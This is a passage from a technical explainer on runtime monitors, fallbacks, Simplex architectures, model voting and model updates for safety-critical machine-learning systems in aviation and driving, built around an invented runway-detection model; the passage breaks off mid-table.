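Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which the researchers take as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 40.8 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 of the 20.2 percentage points of error, not much less than the 9.7 that the monitors caught. Among the outputs that all three monitors accepted, 17.7 per cent were still wrong.

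About 38 per cent of the internals monitor's rejections caught real model errors, compared with about 22 per cent for each of the other two monitors. This comparison slightly understates how well the environment monitor works, because it is meant to reject images from outside the operating domain even when the model is right.

In a second experiment, the researchers damaged the test images with noise, fog, blur or excess brightness at three severity levels. The environment monitor could not help, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows four of the fifteen cases, again as percentages of all images.

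| Damage | Model wrong | Errors missed by input monitor | Errors missed by internals monitor | Correct outputs rejected by input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 67.9 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 76.9 | 18.4 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 6.2 | 20.4 | 58.7 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 13.4 |

The input monitor caught every error on noisy images because it rejected practically all noisy images, including those the model got right. On frosted blur, both monitors missed about 85 per cent of the errors.

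The researchers conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems. Their detector was far less accurate than the invented runway model. They also judged each image separately, so the results do not show how often a monitor would catch an error that lasts for several images.

### A million landings

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the runway model just meets its limit and is persistently wrong in one landing in 10,000, or 100 in a million. Suppose also that a single monitor catches 99 per cent of these errors, the share that the earlier calculation assumed the aircraft's other defences would catch together. The monitor also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the landings in which the model is working properly.

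| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model persistently wrong | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Model working properly | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,098** | **989,902** | **1,000,000** |

One missed error in a million landings is what the makers allowed, but only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or 0.98 per cent, are genuine. A pilot who has seen dozens of false alarms and no real one may well start to ignore the alarms, and detecting 99 per cent of errors helps little if nobody acts on the warning. If each alarm leads to an aborted landing, the 9,999 false ones add risks and costs. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 landings.

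The share of alarms that are false rises as the model improves. If the model were persistently wrong in only 10 of a million landings, the same monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine.

The 1 per cent is a rate per landing, which is much harder to achieve than 1 per cent per image. If the monitor raised false alarms independently on 1 per cent of images, 99.8 per cent of approaches would contain at least one. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent of landings, the monitor could wrongly reject only about one image in 60,000. It could also wait for several suspicious outputs in a row before raising an alarm.

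Recent work increasingly measures false alarms over whole sequences. For language models, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers monitors that check a mathematical argument for a system's safety while the system runs. It limits the probability of a false alarm across all of the monitor's readings. This guarantee doesn't cover missed errors, so a buyer would have to look at the paper's experiments for evidence that the monitor catches real problems.

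The 99 per cent detection rate also needs evidence. To support it at 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must catch all of 299 independent persistent errors in testing. The model would take about three million landings to produce that many naturally. Developers therefore have to provoke errors, for example with artificial glare, and then show that the monitor catches natural errors equally well.

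### Late alarms and shared failures

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose that wrong guidance would put the invented aircraft in danger after four seconds, and that a climb away from the runway takes three seconds to have an effect. The monitor then has one second, or six images, to raise the alarm. Waiting for ten suspicious outputs in a row would greatly reduce false alarms, but the alarm would come too late.

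*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) analyzes a similar problem for vehicles that have to keep a safe distance, and sorts situations into levels of risk. At the safest level, the monitor can be wrong about the risk level for two cycles in a row before the vehicle breaks the distance rule. At the next level it can be wrong for one cycle, and at the third it has to be right every time. A monitor that takes readings too rarely may miss a rise in risk and hand over control too late. Shorter cycles help, but they require a faster monitor, and the interval has to work for every speed and acceleration in the operating domain.

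A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, notes that supposedly redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. The runway model and a monitor of its internals share a camera, a processor and training data. In the landing experiment, severe noise made the detector wrong on 81.6 per cent of images and also disrupted the internal values that the monitor relied on, so the monitor missed 94 per cent of the errors.

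Even a few failures shared by the model and its monitor can greatly increase the number of missed errors. Suppose 5 of the 100 persistent errors come from a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting them, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the other 95. It then misses about 6 errors in a million landings, six times the limit. A second monitor that uses the same camera might miss the same five. A comparison with satellite navigation would be more useful, even if it were less accurate on average, because fog on the lens does not affect a satellite receiver.

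### Imperfect monitors and attacked monitors

Some mathematical guarantees for monitored systems assume that the monitor is never wrong. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) instead allows the component that approves each action a small probability of error at every step, plus a separate allowance for flaws in the safety argument made at design time. Adding these up gives a limit for the whole run:

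total risk ≤ allowance for the design + sum of the risks at each step

If the runway model's monitor had a one-in-a-billion risk of approving a dangerous output at each of the 600 steps, the steps would contribute 6 in 10 million to the risk per landing. A design allowance of 1 in 10 million would bring the limit to 7 in 10 million. This sum is valid even if the errors cluster, which is an advantage for camera images. However, the risk at each step must be very low, because a risk of one in 100,000 would raise the limit to about 0.6 per cent per landing.

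*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes another bound, by Sylvester Kaczmarek. The bound uses the monitor's measured rates of missed errors and false alarms, and the spread of its detection delays, to put an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period. Al-Eryani considers it the strongest existing result for imperfect monitors. It assumes that errors occur at random and at measurable rates, which is not true when an attacker chooses when to cause them.

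Al-Eryani studied learned software that controls mobile phone networks, where the monitor depends partly on measurements from phones that an attacker may own. He proved when a monitor can still keep such a system safe. If the attacker controls *q* measurement channels and the measurements are free of noise, the remaining channels must still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2*q* are removed. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, and no monitor that relies on those channels can tell them apart.

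To see why the number doubles, suppose three instruments measure the aircraft's sideways position and an attacker controls one. Removing any two leaves one, which is enough to give the position, so the condition holds. In practice, the two correct instruments outvote the false one. With only two instruments, removing two leaves none. If one shows 0 metres and the other 60, the monitor cannot determine which is false.

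Checking that messages are authentic is not enough, because an authentic message can still mislead the system. A phone can accurately report a bad signal that its owner created on purpose, and a camera can send a genuine image of lights that somebody arranged to look like a runway. A source that the attacker cannot influence helps. In Al-Eryani's example network, three counters of this kind inside the base stations raised the number of corrupted channels that the system could tolerate from two to six.

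When the condition fails, a cautious monitor can work out every situation that fits the measurements and reject the output if any of them is dangerous. The attacker then cannot make the monitor accept a dangerous situation but can still trigger the fallback at will. This could force an aircraft to abort one landing after another while its fuel runs down. The result comes from a preprint about radio networks, and the proof uses simplified linear models of them, so it is only a guide to what an aircraft's monitor would need.

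### What to record for an investigation

Some errors will get past every monitor, and investigators then need to find out why. Under Objective EXP-09 in EASA's concept paper, developers should provide a way to record and retrieve the data that would explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with its user. The paper describes three uses for these data. The operator uses them to check that its flights are safe, and the maker uses them to detect problems such as a gradual change in the inputs. Official investigators use them after an accident, and only this use requires crash-protected storage.

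EASA also sets out how it expects developers to meet the objective:

- Recording starts automatically, no later than the system itself, and continues for as long as the system is operating.
- For routine monitoring, the data show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour. They also show the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, if possible, before it.
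- For accidents, the data allow investigators to reconstruct the full sequence of inputs and outputs, and to identify any breakdown in communication between the system and its user. That may require voice recordings or images of what the user did.
- On an aircraft, the memory survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need help with finding it and tools for reading it.

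A separate objective adds the monitors' results to the list. For the runway model, that means recording the four image properties, the confidence score, the difference from the satellite position and each decision to accept or reject. The record should also identify the model version and the thresholds in force, since an update may change both.

EASA has since begun to write formal rules. It published a first proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

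Images take up most of the space. At three bytes per pixel, a camera like Daedalean's would fill about 22 gigabytes in one approach. Heavy compression would save space, but it alters the pixels, so the model might produce a different output when investigators rerun it. If the software shrinks each image to 512 by 512 pixels before the model processes it, the recorder could store those exact inputs in about half a gigabyte. Keeping only the images around each alarm would save even more space, but investigators would have no images of the errors that raised no alarm.

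## Replacing a rejected output with a safe one

When the monitor rejects an output of the runway model, the flight system still needs something to steer by. Running the model again on the same image would normally produce the same output, and the next image may well cause the same error. The aircraft therefore needs a fallback, which can be a value, a component, a manoeuvre or a person. No fallback is safe in every situation, so engineers have to work out when each one is safe and make sure the system switches to it in time.

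### Fixed values and old positions

A fixed value is the simplest fallback and the easiest to get wrong. If the runway model's fallback were always "on the centreline and on the descent path", the flight system would stop correcting an aircraft that was drifting off course.

Fixed commands have the same problem. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever its obstacle detector fails. The car and a lorry behind it are travelling at 30 metres per second. The car slows by 8 metres per second every second, while the lorry driver reacts after one second and slows by 5. The car stops in 56 metres and the lorry in 120, so they collide unless the lorry was at least 64 metres behind when the car started braking. If the road ahead was clear, the fallback caused the accident. Stopping an infusion pump prevents an overdose of painkiller, but it could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug in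 the pump.

A "no position available" message is a better fixed output for the runway model, because nobody can mistake it for a position. But the flight system then needs its own fallback.

It could use the last output that the monitor accepted. At 70 metres per second, a position held for 0.5 seconds is 35 metres out of date. Most of that is forward movement. On a normal descent the height changes by only about 1.8 metres in that time, and an aircraft drifting at 6 metres per second moves 3 metres sideways. The flight system can do better by adding the distance the aircraft should have covered since then. The remaining error comes from changes in speed. If the sideways speed can change by at most 1 metre per second every second, the sideways error after *t* seconds is at most

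½ × 1 × t² metres

The extrapolation error grows from 0.125 metres after half a second to 4.5 metres after three seconds and 50 metres after ten. If the flight system can tolerate a sideways error of 10 metres, a held position may be too old after 1.7 seconds and an extrapolated one after about 4.5 seconds, and a timer has to enforce these limits.

The last accepted output may also be wrong. Suppose the model marks the parallel taxiway as the runway in one image, the monitor misses the error, and the model finds the real runway in the next image. A check for sudden jumps would reject the correct position, and the fallback would keep repeating the wrong one.

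### Conventional components and safe manoeuvres

A conventionally programmed component can take over for longer. The invented aircraft could calculate its position from satellite navigation and a database of runway coordinates, using software that engineers can verify by traditional methods. Switching to the component is safe if it is accurate enough for that stage of the landing and is unaffected by whatever misled the model. It must also be running already, because a satellite receiver that starts from cold may take tens of seconds to find its position. The component will usually be worse than the model in some respect, since otherwise the makers would not need the model. Satellite navigation, for example, is normally less accurate vertically than horizontally.

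If no usable position remains, the aircraft can abandon the landing and climb away. This *go-around* is safe during most of the approach, but it requires enough fuel for another attempt, working engines and clear airspace ahead. The aircraft can no longer go around once it is on the ground and using reverse thrust. A car's usual fallback is to stop, but stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

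Engineers can chain fallbacks together if each one starts early enough to take effect before the previous one expires. An extrapolated position is usable for 4.5 seconds after the last accepted output, and the climb takes three seconds to have an effect. If satellite navigation is unavailable, the aircraft must therefore start to climb within 1.5 seconds of that output.

### Handing control to a person

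A pilot or driver can deal with situations that the designers did not foresee, but needs time to take over. Most measurements of this time come from cars. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

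Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety requirement, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The long times partly reflect the lack of urgency, so they don't show that a driver would need 26 seconds in an emergency, but the results do show that a system that gives everyone three seconds will hand control to some people who are not ready.

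The hypothetical aircraft covers about 190 metres in 2.7 seconds and 1,800 metres in 26 seconds. It must begin to climb within 1.5 seconds, which is too soon to rely on the pilot, so it has to start climbing automatically. The pilot can take over once it is safely away from the ground.

A person who takes over the controls may also not understand the situation. The autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after the aircraft's airspeed measurements became inconsistent. The aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes later. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift.

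Car regulations allow for some of this delay. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre such as stopping in its lane, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. The human fallback therefore depends on an automatic one that can drive the car safely for those ten seconds.

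### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a widely used way to organise an automatic fallback. Sha (2001) proposed it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* to make complex software more robust. The architecture combines a high-performance *controller* (software that turns measurements into commands) with a simple one that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

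Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been verified and a fast one that may contain bugs. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter them. The wrapper then checks that the list is in order, which is much quicker than sorting it. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

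A command to an aircraft's rudder is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks something else: whether the simple controller could still recover if the aircraft carried out the command. One cycle works like this:

1. The high-performance controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A verified decision module measures the state of the system and works out where the command could lead.
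3. If the simple controller could recover from every possible result, the system carries out the command, even if nobody knows whether it is a good one.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and moves the system back towards safer states.
5. Once the system is well inside the safe region, the high-performance controller may resume.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller uses complex software to optimise control over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

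Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. In the invented aircraft, a runway model that filled the shared memory or blocked the processor could stop even a correct fallback from working, so the fallback may need its own processor.

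### When to switch and when to switch back

The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe form its *recoverable region*. The decision module has to act before the system leaves that region, and it looks at the system only at intervals. The switching condition is therefore:

switch if the system could leave the recoverable region before the simple controller can take effect

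In *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the decision module looks two decision periods ahead. The first period passes before the module checks again, and the second gives the safe controller time to gain control. In the paper's drone example, the untrusted controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe one every 60 and the decision module every 150, so the module looks 300 milliseconds ahead.

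Suppose the invented aircraft must never be more than 60 metres to the side of its planned path. The simple controller can reduce a sideways drift by 1 metre per second every second. An aircraft drifting outwards at *v* metres per second therefore moves another *v*²/2 metres before the drift stops, and it is recoverable if

distance from the path + v²/2 ≤ 60

At 4 metres per second the aircraft needs 8 metres to stop, so the simple controller could recover from as far out as 52 metres. But if the decision module checks every half second and looks two periods ahead, it has to allow for the other controller making the drift worse for another second. The aircraft would then be 4.5 metres further out, drifting at 5 metres per second, and would need another 12.5 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch at 43 metres (60 − 4.5 − 12.5).

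Returning control at the same point would be a mistake, because the high-performance controller could push the aircraft out again as soon as it came back inside 43 metres, and the two controllers might alternate several times a minute. Desai and colleagues return control only from a smaller, "safer" region. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha similarly use two adjustable thresholds, one for leaving the uncertified controller and one for returning to it. If the example aircraft had to be within 20 metres of its path and drifting at no more than 2 metres per second before the high-performance controller took over again, even that controller's worst behaviour would take at least three seconds to trigger another switch.

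Calculating the recoverable region is harder for a real aircraft, whose state includes many more numbers. Engineers often use a *barrier certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is negative for unsafe states and zero or more for permitted starting states, and the engineers prove that the simple controller never lets it fall below zero. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents a method that automatically derives the switching condition from such a proof. The method approximates how fast the number can change, so the check takes little computation.

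If the backup controller can recover from only a small region of states, the system switches to it often and gets little benefit from the better controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes backup controllers designed to cover the largest possible safe region and to recover within a guaranteed time. The backups run at different rates, so the system can choose among them to save processing time.

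All of this depends on knowing the system's state. Desai and colleagues assume that the components that estimate the drone's state are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. If the measured position could be wrong by 15 metres, the aircraft would have to switch at 28 metres instead of 43. The decision module also needs a position from a source other than the runway model. If that model supplied the position and mistook a taxiway for the runway, the assumption would fail just when the aircraft needed to switch, because the position would still look safe.

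### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It takes a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The original design looks up the instruction in a very large table. Researchers have trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which cuts the memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes, according to Pagetti (2023), who worked on certifying such a system. This reduction could let the system run on much smaller computers.

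The networks do not copy the table perfectly, and one wrong turn could cause a collision. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) combine the networks with a conventional component that they call a safety net. Pagetti describes it as a backup for when the networks imitate the table badly.

This problem is much easier than the runway model's because the table supplies the answers, and no such table exists for camera images. Engineers can compare the networks with every entry before the aircraft flies and list the regions where they disagree. In flight, the switch only has to check whether the current situation is in one of those regions. Engineers still have to deal with situations that fall between two entries, which is one reason Pagetti's group also works on mathematical proofs about the networks.

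The memory saving depends on how often the networks are wrong. If the safety net had to store 2 per cent of the original table, it would need about 80 megabytes, far more than the networks themselves. The safety net also cannot correct errors in the table, so the system will reproduce any dangerous instruction the table contains.

### Letting the safety layer use a learned output

Where no table exists, the safety layer needs its own view of the world, and a simple view can make it very cautious. *Perception Simplex*, a design for self-driving cars, pairs a learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

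y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. This gives a maximum safe speed. With made-up values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.3 metres, the detector would always find an obstacle one metre tall within 35 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second can stop in that distance from about 18 metres per second.

The detector cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may make an emergency stop for something harmless in the next lane. The learned system can locate the lanes. But *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety layer from using machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify, because a fault in the model could then spread to the component meant to catch it.

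Bansal and colleagues, who include Sha, argue that the safety layer can safely use a learned function in one case. They draw the software as a diagram in which an arrow from one function to another means that faults can spread from the first to the second. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects it, in either direction, with the function that the safety layer protects. In their system, the safety layer protects a learned obstacle detector. It may use lane detection, because neither lane detection nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. It cannot use a program that prepares images for the obstacle detector, since one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. They also exclude functions that use the obstacle detector's output, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

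Under these conditions, they prove that the car remains protected if obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. The proof does not cover lane detection and obstacle detection failing together, and in that case the new design is riskier than the old one. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a dangerous action directly, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous action is:

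| Design | Formula | If all three are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guaranteed safety in that case, and because a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. But some protection is still lost. If the system puts the lane boundary in the wrong place, the safety layer may classify an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Such double failures may not be rare. In the tested system, one learned driving model finds both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and LiDAR, so fog or glare could affect both, even though the diagram shows no arrow between the two functions.

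They tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's driving on an empty road and replayed it with a parked obstacle present. They ran each set-up ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
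| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. The evidence on collisions is weaker, because ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The safety argument therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. The experiments also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not test the case in which the new design gives up protection.

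In this architecture, the safety layer can also report the obstacle to the planning software and let it try again, instead of overriding the learned system at once. The safety layer then intervenes only if the new plan is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues tested this separately, in another simulator, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes early enough, so reporting the obstacle would do little to help a slow planner.

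### Checking a proof during operation

A barrier certificate can itself be a neural network, trained together with the controller. It counts as a proof only after a verifier has checked it, and the check can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, studied a simulated satellite approaching another one. After two hours, a standard verifier had not finished checking a certificate with eight layers of 16 units.

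Their alternative is to check the certificate during operation, and only for states the satellite could reach soon. The satellite's state consists of six numbers, so a verifier that tested ten values of each would have to check a million combinations. Ten points might be enough to cover the short path the satellite actually takes. In practice the monitor has to check a region around that path, because the exact path is not known in advance.

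The monitor must look ahead by the time the fallback needs plus two monitoring intervals, for much the same reason that SOTER looks two periods ahead. In the tests, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller had 100 milliseconds between commands. These averages do not give the worst-case execution time that a certified system would need.

Having the monitor look further ahead gives the fallback more time but also triggers it more often. For a certificate known to be faulty, the monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the proof fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that a collision is coming. Henzinger and colleagues add that the warning may come too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region.

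### Acting on the riskiest possibility

Henzinger's monitor relies on an accurate estimate of the current state, so a wrong runway position would make it check the wrong region. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead assume that the perception model may be wrong but that its errors follow a pattern. Before deployment, they collect pairs of true and perceived states and train a second network to predict which true states could have produced each output. During operation, the system acts as if the riskiest of those states were the real one. If the system estimates from the camera image that the car in front is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

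They tested this in simulation with three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, making 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception models, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those safe, and the nine that were already safe stayed safe. Journeys with the correction took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car was not avoiding accidents just by driving very slowly.

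The mathematical guarantee requires the true state always to be among the predicted ones. On test data it was among them 91.2 per cent of the time, and Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe to the exceptions. The controller seems to have mattered as well. With the same perception models and correction, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third.

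The method also assumes that one possible state is the riskiest, so that any action that keeps the car safe in that state would keep it safe in the others. This is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, if nothing is close behind. The assumption fails if the hypothetical aircraft might be 20 metres to the left or 20 metres to the right of the centreline, because steering to correct one error would make the other worse. The aircraft would then have to climb away.

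Neither method removes the need for the other fallbacks. The certificate monitor signals when to switch but needs a separate controller or manoeuvre to take over. The perception correction supplies a replacement value itself, but it works only for errors similar to those in its training data.

### Voting among several models

Another approach is to run three models and use the answer that most of them give. If each model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

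3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

If three models are each wrong on 1 per cent of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 34 times less often than one model. Suppose instead that a tenth of each model's errors are common to all three. They then fail together on 0.1 per cent of images, where voting cannot help. Their other errors, 0.9 per cent for each model, coincide by chance on about 0.02 per cent of images. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.12 per cent of images, which is only eight times better than one model.

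The more reliable the models are, the more the shared errors matter. If *p* is each model's error rate and *s* the share of errors that are common to all, then approximately

majority error = s × p + 3 × ((1 − s) × p)²

When *p* is small, the second term is negligible, so the improvement cannot be much more than 1/*s*. The table applies this to the two error rates used for the invented aircraft's models.

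| | One model | Majority, independent errors | Majority, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per image | 1% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Landings with a persistent error | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If the aircraft had no other defences, voting could fail no more than once in a million landings. A designer who assumed that failures were independent would think voting easily met that limit, when its failure rate was ten times the limit.

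Even in conventional software, programs written separately tend not to fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 programs separately from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would produce, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Some cases were difficult for many of the programmers.

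Machine-learning models may also share training data and designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. This may not hold for runway detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that three good models from three suppliers will fail independently.

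Developers can measure how often two models fail together by running both on their own recordings. If each model is wrong on 1 per cent of 120,000 images and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 12 of the same images. If a tenth of each model's errors have a cause shared with the other, the number will be about 130. The recordings must include the conditions most likely to mislead both models, such as low sun, or the test will underestimate how often they fail together.

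For positions, the voter can take the middle value of the three instead of looking for two identical answers. If the models put the aircraft 2, 3 and 150 metres from the centreline, the middle value is 3 and the one bad output has no effect. Even two wrong outputs do no harm if one is too high and the other too low. But if two models mistake the same taxiway for the runway and report 149 and 151 metres, the voter will choose 149.

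As with monitors, using different sensors is likely to reduce shared errors. Voting also takes more computing time. Running three models at 120 milliseconds each would take 360 milliseconds on one processor, more than twice the time between images, so the aircraft would need more processors. If the three positions are far apart, voting shows that something is wrong but not which model to trust, so the aircraft still needs one of the other fallbacks.

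## Why deployed models are updated and what an update can break

Monitors and fallbacks limit the harm from a wrong output, but the model will probably make the same mistake when the same conditions return. To prevent that, its makers have to change the model. The new version may fail where the old one was reliable. Engineers have also tuned the monitor and the flight software to the old version, and pilots have got used to it.

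### Reasons for an update

Operational reasons for an update arise from running the system. The makers find a defect, a customer opens a new site, or new recordings allow better training. Epic's revised sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own records, is an update of this kind. A supplier may also stop making the chip the model runs on, so the makers have to convert the model for another chip even if they want its behaviour to stay the same.

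Developers sometimes update models for legal reasons, such as new rules or a duty to delete data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' photographs. A developer who still needs such a model has to train a new one without the forbidden data, because there is no simple way to remove one person's photographs from a model's weights.

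A recall is another legal reason to update a model, although the update often comes first. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the defect reports that manufacturers must file, which cover software as well as brakes and airbags. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed one in May 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before a release of 7 November 2024, so newer software had existed for six months when Waymo filed the report.

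A model may need updating because the world around it changes, through new roads, seasons, diseases, equipment or habits. Roadworks, for example, can change a motorway overnight. In 2026, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

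Makers can look for early signs that a model needs changing. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) suggests counting events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops or handovers to a human driver.

### The risk of changing and the risk of waiting

Suppose several airports used by operator A repaint their runways, and the runway model's failure rate rises from 0.8 to 2 landings in 10,000, twice the limit. A retrained version fails in 0.5 landings in 10,000 in tests. But the developers think there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a serious fault that the tests missed, which would raise its failure rate to 50 in 10,000. The expected rate after the update is then

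0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 3.0 failures in 10,000 landings

That is worse than keeping the old model. The update has the lower expected rate only if the chance of such a fault is below about 3 per cent.

The expected rate is lower if the developers can withdraw a bad update quickly. If they find the fault in the first tenth of the period and return to the old version for the rest, the rate falls to about 0.8 in 10,000. Even with this lower average, there is still a small chance of a very dangerous few weeks. The 5 per cent is also a judgement, which developers can check only against the record of their earlier updates.

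The makers can also restrict the system's use and leave the model unchanged for a while. For example, they could keep the runway guidance off at the repainted airports. Picardi and colleagues describe added operating restrictions as one way to keep a safety case valid without changing the model.

Waymo did something similar after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Its software could slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that they had the interim update by the end of 20 April.

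Restrictions work only if the makers know which conditions cause the trouble and the operator can recognise them in time. Restrictions also take away the model's help, so if pilots land without guidance at the repainted airports, the comparison has to include the risk of those landings.

### Counting the correct answers that an update loses

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is

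cases right before and wrong now / all cases tested

Suppose the developers of the runway model collect 10,000 difficult images, each from a different approach. The old version is right on 95 per cent of them and the new version on 96 per cent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
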